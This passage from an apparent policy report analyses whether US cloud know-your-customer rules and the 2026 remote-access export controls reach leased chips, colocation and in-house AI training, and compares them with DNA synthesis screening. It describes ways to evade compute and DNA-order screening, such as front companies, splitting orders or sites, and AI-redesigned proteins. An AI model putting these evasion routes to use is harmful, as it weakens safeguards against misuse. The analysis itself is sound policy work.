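This wording comes from Executive Order 13984 and closely follows a definition that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2011. Under NIST's definition, the consumer does not manage or control the underlying infrastructure. The order added "typically" and "most", so a customer that controls some of the hardware can still be a cloud customer. The order also dropped NIST's requirements that a cloud share its machines among many customers and let them add or release capacity quickly, so a server dedicated to one customer can count as IaaS.

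BIS clearly meant "consumer" to include companies as well as individuals, since it would have made corporate customers name their owners. An IaaS "account" is any formal business relationship for providing IaaS in which someone records the transactions, so the term covers a privately negotiated six-year contract worth billions of dollars as well as an online sign-up.

A cluster rented from a company such as CoreWeave is therefore a very large set of dedicated servers. CoreWeave counts as a provider even if it leases the building and owes money on the chips, because a provider only has to offer the product, not own the hardware.

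### Chips leased from a financing company

A chip-leasing vehicle is a company that borrows money to buy AI chips and leases them out, often to a single user. Lenders like this structure because the chips and the rent both secure the loan. An AI laboratory that leases from one gets dedicated chips without paying for them up front, as Anthropic did with Google's chips.

A company that leases out working racks and then leaves the customer to run them could reasonably be considered an IaaS provider. BIS introduced IaaS as the ability to run software on "servers offered for rent or lease", and Order 13984 calls for rules on verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". The definition also includes "unmanaged" products, which the provider is responsible only for making available.

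The argument against counting a lease as a cloud service is stronger if the laboratory runs the chips itself. In the same introductory sentence, BIS wrote that IaaS customers avoid the direct costs of maintaining and operating the servers. The Commerce Department's 2021 request for comments described IaaS in nearly the same way. A laboratory that leases chips and runs them normally pays both costs. BIS's explanation of the definition also refers to customers who contract for access to hardware they do not manage or control, but this laboratory's technicians can open the racks. The leasing company may have no engineers, no network connection to the machines and no way of measuring their use.

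The answer would depend on the contract. If the leasing company also hired people to maintain the chips and gave the laboratory access over a network, the deal would be hard to distinguish from a rental of dedicated servers. If it promised only to replace faulty chips, as a manufacturer does under a warranty, it would look more like a finance company. The definition has no test for cases in between.

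A cloud company that leases or sells chips might have to report the deal even if the chips are not an IaaS product. The reporting duty covers an IaaS provider's "transactions" with foreign persons that could result in the training of a large model, and BIS defined a transaction to include any exchange of value for a good or service. Suppose Google sold 50,000 of its chips to a laboratory in Paris for use in the laboratory's own building. Google might have to report the sale because it runs a cloud, while a chipmaker without a cloud would have no such duty for an identical sale. BIS probably did not intend this result, and a court might confine the duty to a provider's cloud business.

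### The arguments over colocation

The best argument for covering colocation is that the definition lists networks among the computing resources, and many colocation companies sell internet connections and links between tenants as well as space. BIS also wanted a broad reading. It included domain name resolution, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address, although customers do not run operating systems on it. It left out domain name registration because a registrar provides no processing, storage, network or other basic computing resource. That reason would not exclude a colocation company that sells network connections.

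This argument is too broad, however, because it would also cover an ordinary internet service provider, which sells a network too. The definition requires the customer to run software with what the provider supplies, but a colocation tenant runs its software on machines it brought. The tenant also controls most of the hardware by cost. Even if transformers and chillers count as "underlying hardware", the tenant's racks make up about three-quarters of the total cost at current GB300 prices.

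Plain colocation therefore probably falls outside the definition. A wholesale lease or a build-to-suit data center is even less likely to qualify, because the tenant often arranges its own network connections and sometimes runs the building.

Managed colocation is harder to classify. The definition includes "managed" products, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and a landlord does this when its technicians replace failed chips and install system software. But the definition is describing a product that already provides computing, and in managed colocation the computing comes from the tenant's own machines. The question could soon matter for frontier AI. In December 2025 Oracle's management told investors it was exploring deals in which customers would bring their own chips to Oracle's data centers. Oracle would be running machines that belonged to its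 customer, an arrangement the definition does not mention.

Colocation companies also sell cloud services from the same buildings. Equinix, one of the largest, lists "offloading infrastructure ownership and management" among the reasons customers buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS) in *What Is Colocation-Based Infrastructure as a Service?* (2023). A colocation company is an IaaS provider for any cage where it owns the servers and rents them out, but it is probably only a landlord for cages where the tenant owns the servers.

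### What lawyers and companies made of it

Few responses to the proposal discussed landlords directly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thought the rule would apply to a fairly narrow group that included "certain data center operators". It did not say which ones, but may have meant companies that rent out servers in their own buildings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes IaaS as remote access to servers, storage, networking and virtualization, which fits a cloud much better than a building. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned technology companies that the definition of IaaS was "expansive", citing content delivery and domain name services as examples.

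i2Coalition, whose members include data center companies, assumed that "direct providers" meant those that own and operate both the facilities and the computing equipment. A landlord whose tenants bring their own machines would not meet that description. The group still thought the definition dangerously vague. It pointed out that the closest census category, which includes web hosts and data processing companies, has more than 17,000 firms, compared with BIS's upper estimate of 1,837.

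Trade groups that wanted a narrower definition were mostly concerned with services other than data center leasing. CTA (2024), which represents consumer technology companies, asked BIS to exclude blockchain products, content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. Software companies wanted BIS to exclude finished applications that run in the cloud. Data center landlords would probably have asked for an exclusion too if they had expected the rule to cover them, but the lack of such a request in a few comments is weak evidence.

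### Two facilities with several parties

The data center developer Crusoe built the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, through a joint venture with outside investors. Oracle, the cloud company, leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and rents the computing capacity to OpenAI.

Oracle would have been the IaaS provider at Abilene. It would have had little to do for OpenAI, an American company, but it would have had to screen the customer if that had been a Paris laboratory instead. The joint venture would probably have had no duty to screen its tenant. This would matter little, because an identity check would only have turned up Oracle, a well-known cloud company.

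In Anthropic's expansion with Google's chips, a financing company owns the chips, several developers own the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips for its own use. If Anthropic were based in Paris, the financing company and the developers would probably not be providing IaaS, for the reasons above.

A contractor that runs the machines every day would be the most likely to have a duty. An IaaS provider need not own hardware, so a contractor that controls the machines and gives the laboratory access to them comes close to BIS's description of a third party providing access. But the laboratory could argue that it already has the right to use the chips and pays the contractor only for labor. It could also hire the technicians itself, in which case no outside company would run the machines.

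So at a site like this, perhaps no one would have to identify a foreign laboratory or report its training run, even though several outside companies each knew part of what was happening. Such arrangements may become more common. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) covers new deals involving Hut 8, Blackstone, Amazon's cloud business and others, and describes the financing of AI data centers as increasingly sophisticated.

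### How EU law treats landlords

European Union law avoids much of this uncertainty by regulating data center landlords separately from cloud providers. The 2022 NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, defines a cloud computing service as one that gives on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". It separately defines a "data centre service", which covers buildings that house, connect and operate computer equipment, together with their power and cooling. According to the directive's introduction, data centers are not always part of a cloud, and lawmakers wanted to cover those that are not.

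Colocation easily fits the data center definition. A wholesale lease of a hall with working power and cooling probably fits too, but the lease of an empty shell that the tenant equips itself may not. A large AI cluster reserved for one customer may not be a cloud computing service, because it is neither very elastic nor shared. The company that runs it might still be providing a data center service, and since the two categories carry similar duties, the classification matters less than it would under the American proposal.

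Those duties are about security. Both kinds of provider must manage cyber risks, register with the authorities and report serious incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. Neither has to identify its customers. The directive requires only businesses that register domain names to verify customers' details. Its definition of a data center service also excludes in-house corporate data centers, so a laboratory that owned and ran its own site would not be providing one. American lawmakers could borrow the definition, but they would have to write a customer screening duty themselves.

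### What a landlord knows

A landlord already knows a good deal about a tenant that leases tens of megawatts. It has normally checked the tenant's finances, because its lenders want to know who will pay the rent. It knows how much power it has promised the tenant and usually how much the tenant uses. It can also tell what kind of equipment it is housing. A GB300 rack needs about 150 kilowatts, including cooling, more than ten times as much as a rack of ordinary servers, so a tenant that wants a hall full of such racks almost certainly plans to use them for AI.

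The landlord could estimate the largest training run that a tenant could carry out from the power alone. 25 megawatts can run about 17,200 H100s at 1,450 watts each, which could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The same power can run about 11,800 GB300 GPUs, which would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time. A landlord that did not know the type of chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two. As chips become more efficient, the government would also have to keep lowering a threshold set in megawatts to catch runs of the same size.

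A landlord would find it harder than a cloud company to tell what a tenant is using its chips for, and even cloud companies say they can't tell. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several trade groups told the Commerce Department that providers do not readily have access to information on customers' AI training practices. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, wrote that providers lack the technical ability to distinguish among uses of large amounts of computing. These groups had an interest in playing down what their members could find out, and later experiments with chip readings suggest that a cloud company could detect most training. A landlord has no access to those readings. It might learn something from how its power use varies over time, but the evidence for whole buildings comes from simulations.

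The landlord may not know who is using the machines. i2Coalition noted that an infrastructure owner often has no reason to hold the final customer's contact or payment details, because a reseller deals with that customer and keeps those details from its suppliers. A data center tenant that rents out computing is in the reseller's position. A duty on landlords would therefore have to require tenants to disclose whether they use the machines themselves, and any tenant that rents them out would have to screen its own customers.

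Landlords learn of a developer's plans earlier than cloud companies do. A developer planning a build-to-suit site has to choose a landlord and specify its power and cooling needs a year or more before the first chip arrives. Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud company would have reported a training run within 15 days of the transaction, possibly only weeks before the run began. A landlord's notice would contain less information about the run but could give the government much longer to ask questions.

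### What a landlord could refuse

A landlord can turn down a prospective tenant for almost any commercial reason, so the law could easily require it to verify the tenant's owners before signing a lease. Cutting off a tenant later is much harder. A typical lease promises continuous power and makes the landlord pay for interruptions. The law could excuse a landlord that acted on a government order, but someone would still have to decide quickly whether the order was justified. Cutting the power would also stop everything else the tenant was doing in the building, including answering users' questions.

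The landlord also has a strong financial reason not to scrutinize its tenant. Its lenders financed a build-to-suit site because one tenant promised to pay rent for 15 or 20 years. If that tenant leaves, the landlord still owes the debt, and the building may not suit anyone else. SpaceX has a similar problem with its largest cloud customer, but it can rent the chips to someone else, while a landlord is left with an empty building if the tenant takes its chips away. A duty to notify the government before signing a lease would therefore probably work better than a duty to evict.

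### What landlord screening would cost

The cost would depend mainly on how many tenants the duty covered. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has estimated that the United States has about 5,000 data centers. Some have no tenants, and others have hundreds. If the average were 20, a duty to check every tenant would require about 100,000 checks.

Estimates of the cost of a check vary widely. BIS assumed that identifying a cloud customer would take 20 minutes, which i2Coalition put at $39. The coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. The 100,000 checks would cost $3.9 million at $39 each, and between $50 million and $450 million at the banks' figures. BIS estimated that its whole cloud rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

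Twenty minutes may be enough to check a small customer with a valid passport, but it is far too short for a laboratory whose owners include several investment funds. However, only large tenants matter for frontier training. If the duty began at 25 megawatts and covered 500 leases, even the most expensive bank-style reviews would cost $2.25 million in total, less than the installed price of 30 GB300 GPUs. Landlords and their lenders already do some of the same work when they check a tenant's credit.

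Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that cloud companies would have to set up new compliance teams and that small providers would struggle to pay for them. He suggested requirements that vary with a provider's size, complexity, products and risk. A landlord's size would be a poor basis for setting requirements, because the legal owner of a huge build-to-suit site is often a company that exists only to hold that building and has no employees. The law would have to base requirements on the size of the lease and place the duty on whoever manages the property.

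BSA proposed that AI reporting duties fall on customers instead of their providers. For data centers, the duty would then apply no matter who owned the chips or the building. But the government would have only the developer's own account of its training. A landlord's meter records could provide a partial check, because a developer that reported a small training run would have trouble explaining why it had used 80 megawatts for five months. The landlord would not have to judge what the tenant was doing.

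Any of these duties would probably need a new executive order or a law from Congress, since Order 13984 is about IaaS. They would also have to cover American tenants to be of much use, because otherwise the five largest American developers would remain exempt.

A developer could avoid having a landlord by buying its own building. For a training run the size of Grok 4's, the racks would cost about $3.2 billion and the building and power equipment another $1.1 billion. A company that had already raised the money for the racks could probably borrow much of the rest.

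## Do the 2026 export controls on remote access reach what the proposed rule missed?

The US export rule of November 2026 covers several arrangements that the 2024 proposal would have missed, including foreign clouds that own their chips. But its main restriction applies only when the company using the computing comes from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It places no duty on an American laboratory that trains on its own machines in the United States.

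### A license for the chips

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 without a US license could rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover supplying computing power over a network, where the customer's data crosses a border but the chip does not.

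BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, gets around this by controlling the chip instead of the rental. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license to export advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the party knows that they are for a data center that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide each application case by case.

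The rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data center in Norway needs a license if it rents enough computing to a laboratory in Beijing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

The control also applies after the chips are sold. Suppose the Norwegian data center buys 5,000 accelerators for European customers and starts renting them to the Beijing laboratory two years later. The chips have not moved, but export law treats a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, then needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

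US export rules often exempt foreign-made products when controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. The new control has no such "de minimis" exemption, so a manufacturer that builds American chips into its own servers can't avoid the control on the grounds that the chips are a small share of the servers' value.

Data centers already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat would worry a growing cloud company more than a company that already has all the chips it wants.

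The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show people. The exemption may be hard to police because the same accelerators can train a language model. A company could install thousands of accelerators for a video app and switch some to other work, and BIS would need the data center operator's help to find out.

### How much computing is significant?

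The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's TPP, in effect, as its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

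That many H100s need about 1.1 megawatts. A GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them, or a little over four racks, would reach the threshold.

This is a very low threshold by frontier standards. A cluster of 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the interim reporting threshold in the Biden order. The new rule will therefore cover many customers who use far less computing power than training a frontier model requires.

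Because TPP measures speed rather than total work, a customer can't stay below the threshold by stopping a training run halfway and moving to another provider. The customer could try to spread the run over many sites, but keeping each site below the threshold would take at least 66 data centers for 50,000 H100s.

The rule would probably count those sites together anyway, because it adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A single training run spread across sites needs much of that sharing. But many ordinary cloud companies also link their sites, and the firm suggests they consider separating the computing that serves customers from embargoed countries.

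It is less clear whether a data center must add together the computing it rents to several small customers. BIS's explanation refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data center renting 50 H100s to each of 20 Chinese customers would be above the threshold if it had to combine them, but far below it otherwise.

### Accelerators without a bit length

TPP is an awkward measure even for ordinary digital chips. If a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. The GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, 50% more than the GB200's, because it is especially fast at four-bit arithmetic. Yet the two chips have about the same speed in the eight-bit arithmetic common in training. Only 200 GB300s are needed to reach the threshold.

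Analog and photonic chips are harder to fit into the definition, which uses the bit length of the inputs to a multiplication. Inside these chips, the inputs are voltages or amounts of light. Most of these chips receive digital numbers and convert them, so a manufacturer could report the converter's precision. But electrical or optical noise may make the true precision lower, and the manufacturer and BIS could reasonably disagree about which figure to use.

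Lightmatter's photonic processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is about 1,050 if those are counted as 16-bit operations, and half that if they are counted as 8-bit. Both figures are below 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the export list covers any chip. A data center could install 12,000 of these processors, with a combined TPP of more than 12 million using the 16-bit figure, and none would count toward the threshold.

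The formula for total processing performance (TPP) counts multiplications followed by additions, but some neuromorphic chips mostly add up pulses, so a maker could argue that their TPP is close to zero. BIS would probably resist this, since its notes to the export list name neural and in-memory processors among the covered types. Instead of using TPP, it could rate unusual chips by how quickly they train a standard model, as the MLPerf tests do. This problem doesn't matter much for frontier training yet.

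### How the two rules differ

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 remote-access control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A foreign customer's account, or a large training run | Exporting, reexporting or transferring chips for a data center above the TPP threshold |
| Who bears it | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, and data center owners and operators abroad |
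| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Does it matter who owns the machines? | Yes, since a developer that owns them has no provider | Less, since an older control covers chips sold to these companies |
| Are US sites covered? | Yes, if they serve foreign customers | Apparently not |
| Are US laboratories covered? | Hardly, beyond a check that they are American | No |

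The new rule is also stricter where it applies. The 2024 proposal required only a report on a training run, but BIS can now refuse a license before the chips arrive.

Surprisingly, chips that stay in the United States should not trigger the requirement, because exporting, reexporting and transferring in the legal sense all involve a foreign country. BIS's wording is inconsistent on this point, referring to data centers "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas" data centers in another. The 2024 proposal would clearly have required a report if a Beijing laboratory rented 50,000 accelerators in Texas from an American hyperscaler. That rental appears to fall outside section 744.24, although other restrictions, such as those on military users, could still apply.

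### A Chinese-owned site abroad

If the Beijing laboratory stopped renting and built its own data center in Mexico, the 2024 proposal would not have applied, but the laboratory's chip supplier would need a US license. That requirement has been in force since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even when they are located elsewhere.

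In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the existing requirement into a new worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied to the most advanced chips. BIS confirmed that it did, but until further notice allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

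The requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and BIS normally refuses these applications. So the Beijing laboratory has more freedom to rent than to own. It can rent up to the threshold without a license, and above that BIS reviews the data center's application case by case.

A BIS license requirement on chip sales does address in-house training, because the owner of a site has to buy its chips from someone. It is less effective if the laboratory uses a front company, and it does little about sites filled with Huawei's chips, since Huawei won't apply to BIS for a license.

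### A colocated cluster

Suppose a Singaporean cloud company puts 5,000 of its own GPUs in a Malaysian landlord's building and rents them to the Beijing laboratory. The 2024 proposal would have missed this too, but the November rule covers it. The cloud company would most naturally apply for the license, since it decides who uses the chips. But BIS also mentions the "operator of the overseas data center", which could mean the landlord if it runs the building, so landlords abroad have some reason to ask who their tenants' customers are.

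A different part of the rule determines whether a French company's cluster is covered. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. If a Paris laboratory wants to run its own GPUs in Singapore, its supplier needs a license, whether the GPUs go into a colocation hall or the laboratory's own building. Neither part of the rule applies if the laboratory puts them in Ireland instead.

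The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered more of these owners. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, buyers in a group of close allies, including France and Ireland, would have had to certify, for certain shipments, that they would not transfer the chips outside the group, even by renting them out. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have received the certification in advance. The November rule formally ended that system, and BIS now has no general licensing requirement for large privately owned clusters in most allied countries.

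### An American laboratory's own site

The November rule does not apply to an American laboratory that builds a data center in Texas, because the laboratory exports nothing. If it builds one in Ireland for its own use, its supplier does not need a license either.

A site in Malaysia would leave more of a record. The license requirement for the five countries exempts companies headquartered in the United States only if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them, according to Morrison Foerster. The government would therefore learn about chips going to an American developer's own site even if no cloud provider was involved. It would not learn what the developer trained on them, and the developer could avoid the reports by building elsewhere.

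### Customer screening as a condition of sale

The January 2026 rule comes closer to a KYC duty. It lets BIS consider applications to sell certain chips to users in China or Macau case by case, instead of refusing nearly all of them as before (Federal Register, 2026). The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, criteria that the Nvidia H200 meets but the GB200 does not. Baker McKenzie (2026) connects the change to a 25 percent tariff that President Trump imposed on such chips the same day.

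In return, the exporter must describe to BIS the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out military, intelligence and blacklisted users, and list the intended remote customers from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their speed.

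The rule would be useful even if a Chinese developer bought the chips for its own training. The developer would have no remote customers to list, but BIS would still know who had bought the chips and how many. BIS would not receive reports on training runs, however, and the rule does not forbid a commercial laboratory from training a frontier model.

BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it can hardly inspect a Chinese cloud company's customer records at will. BIS's main leverage is that it can refuse the company's next license, which matters only while the company wants more American chips.

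The January rule also treats a laboratory differently depending on where it builds. An application to ship H200s from the United States to its Beijing site gets case-by-case review, while one for its Mexico site faces a presumption of denial. BIS can ask for much the same information in both cases, so the difference reflects trade policy more than screening.

### Objections to the November rule

Cloud companies abroad face most of the new compliance work. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, warned in August that restrictions on remote use could increase compliance requirements in Southeast Asia. A threshold of 760 H100s will cover data centers whose Chinese customers are game companies or banks. BIS could reply that the threshold is lenient, because selling even one chip to the same companies requires a license. BIS calls the new control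 "a logical extension of existing controls".

BIS's estimates of the burden such rules impose seem unreliable. It expected the January rule to bring 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time to collect a buyer's KYC procedures, security measures and customer list.

Enforcement may be harder still. An exporter can ask a data center about its customers before the sale, but those customers may change a month later. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore would be difficult to classify. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, but a determined buyer can use a company with no visible link to China.

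BIS responds by pressuring governments as well as companies. It says that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing, and that it may add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. This could persuade governments to police their own data centers, but it could also punish honest cloud companies for evasion by others in their country.

Companies can also object to the rule on the basis of its legal history. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data center deployments "contestable". A company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2025 could argue that it relied on BIS's own reading of the law in the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

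Critics also have reason to object to how the rule was made. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan that this was a first for a BIS rule. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, but will accept them until January 19, 2027. The lack of consultation may explain some of the uncertainty about linked sites and small customers, but advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and data centers time to stock up on chips. BIS consulted the public on its customer screening rule in 2021 and 2024 and never finished it.

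China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chinese developers may also move to domestic chips sooner, which would leave BIS fewer sales to impose conditions on.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could close the gap for sites in the United States. It would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could control a foreign person's use of a chip over a network, even if the chip itself was never exported. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

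The bill would let BIS decide which uses of remote access need a license. It defines remote access by where the user and the chip are, regardless of who owns the chip. BIS might therefore be able to require a license when a laboratory in Paris trains on its own cluster in Texas. The 2024 proposal probably missed this case, and section 744.24 does not cover it. An American laboratory would still not need a license to use its own machines, because the bill concerns access by foreign persons.

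## What have regulators done when other screened activities moved in-house?

When people no longer needed the company that screened them, regulators have asked makers of the new equipment to screen buyers, monitored the points where users still deal with a company that screens customers, and placed legal duties on users. The closest precedents for a developer leaving the cloud are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory and cryptocurrency wallets that work without an exchange. US guidance on the DNA machines came 16 years after experts had suggested intervening with the machines' owners, and the Treasury never finished its rule on wallets.

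### When a third party can enforce the law

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalize people for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He uses "gatekeeper" to mean someone who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by declining to sign a company's accounts.

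He thought this worked well only under four conditions. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer, because otherwise the state could rely on those. The gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in. It must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer can find in the market. And the law must be able to make the gatekeeper look for misconduct at a reasonable cost.

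A later model covers any third party that helps to regulate, including those that only advise or inspect. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator, a target and an intermediary that contributes something the regulator lacks. In cloud screening, the Commerce Department is the regulator, the AI developer is the target, and the cloud company is the intermediary, contributing its billing records and its ability to end service. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), by the same three scholars, stresses that it matters who selects the intermediary. An AI developer selects and pays its own cloud company.

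Moving in-house threatens Kraakman's condition about alternatives, because the wrongdoer's best alternative may be to need no gatekeeper at all. A target does better without the intermediary when:

s < b + q·v

Here s is the extra cost to the customer of doing the activity in-house, and b is the burden of being screened, in paperwork, delay and lost privacy. The chance that the intermediary refuses or reports the customer is q, and v is the customer's loss if that happens. An honest customer has a q close to zero and usually a small b, so it leaves the intermediary only if doing the work in-house costs about the same or less. A customer with something to hide will pay much more to leave.

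As s falls, the customers with the most to hide leave first. While s is still above zero, few honest customers would go to the trouble of leaving, so a regulator has some reason to suspect those who do. Once s falls below zero, honest customers leave too, and doing without the intermediary is no longer suspicious. Large AI developers may already have reached this point, because owning chips can cost them less than renting on a long contract.

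Sometimes the law prevents companies from moving a screened activity in-house by requiring an outside intermediary. A listed company, for example, must have an outside auditor however good its own accountants are. No law requires an AI developer to use an outside cloud company.

### DNA made to order, and DNA made in the laboratory

A biologist who needs a particular gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the DNA. In 2002, scientists in New York showed why this might be dangerous by making a working poliovirus from DNA that anyone could order. Companies began comparing orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who was buying. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, but it covered only companies selling double-stranded DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening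 policies*).

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA itself instead of ordering it, so no outside supplier sees or checks the sequence. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed licensing the instruments and their chemicals. A 2007 report on governance options listed the owners of benchtop synthesizers as one of three places where the government could intervene, alongside DNA suppliers and users.

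In October 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its guidance to benchtop machines that synthesize nucleic acids. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) recommends that manufacturers verify that each buyer is a legitimate member of the scientific community and sell only to buyers that control who uses the machine. The machine should compare every sequence with an up-to-date database before making it, and should flag any attempt to tamper with the machine. HHS also encouraged manufacturers to have the machine log what it makes.

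HHS also addressed synthesizers that manufacturers had already sold. Some run only on chemicals supplied by their manufacturer, so HHS recommended screening everyone who buys those chemicals, including owners who had never been screened. The manufacturer then keeps some of the power a cloud company has to cut off a customer, as long as nobody else sells the chemicals.

Resale of DNA synthesizers is harder to control. When HHS published draft guidance in 2022, commenters pointed out that a manufacturer would have to track each machine throughout its life, and that the draft did not explain how. The final guidance, which was voluntary, suggested relying on the supply of chemicals, asking owners to report transfers, or verifying each new user's account. It also encouraged institutions that make their own DNA to follow the same recommendations as suppliers.

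In 2024, the White House tried to enforce the guidance by making it a condition of federal research money. Funded scientists would have had to buy DNA and synthesizers from companies that declared they followed a new screening framework. The condition was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, along with a plan to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Both deadlines passed. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues described researchers as confused about which rules still applied.

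The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*. The requirements phase in over 340 days, so they should all be in force by October 2027.

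The policy covers only new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange older ones, but they don't have to, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that someone could evade screening by dividing an order among several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would get enough money to implement the policy.

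A condition on research funding also does not apply to anyone who does not receive that funding. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close this gap with an existing text.

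The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that two senators introduced in January, would cover anyone who sells DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States, including resellers. Inspectors would audit sellers and send them fake suspicious orders at random intervals, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, the European Union is considering a similar law with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

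### What tests of DNA screening found

The screening that benchtop machines let people avoid is uneven. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, Esvelt and two co-authors placed disguised orders for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply it. Twelve of those companies belonged to the industry's main screening consortium. The consortium replied that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had screened them properly.

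That reply is partly convincing. A supplier that recognizes a respected laboratory has some reason to be less cautious, so the test can't show how often a stranger would have succeeded. But it suggests that a good affiliation can make up for a suspicious order, and a criminal could try to use someone else's affiliation.

In 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organizations used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software would miss them. They then helped develop a patch that reduced the share missed to 3 percent. Suppliers could install the patch centrally, but a manufacturer might struggle to update DNA synthesizers in thousands of laboratories, especially if the owners kept them offline.

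Many suppliers may not screen at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the rest may screen without advertising it. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set a goal that more than 80 percent of companies supplying DNA or synthesizers will screen both orders and customers by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

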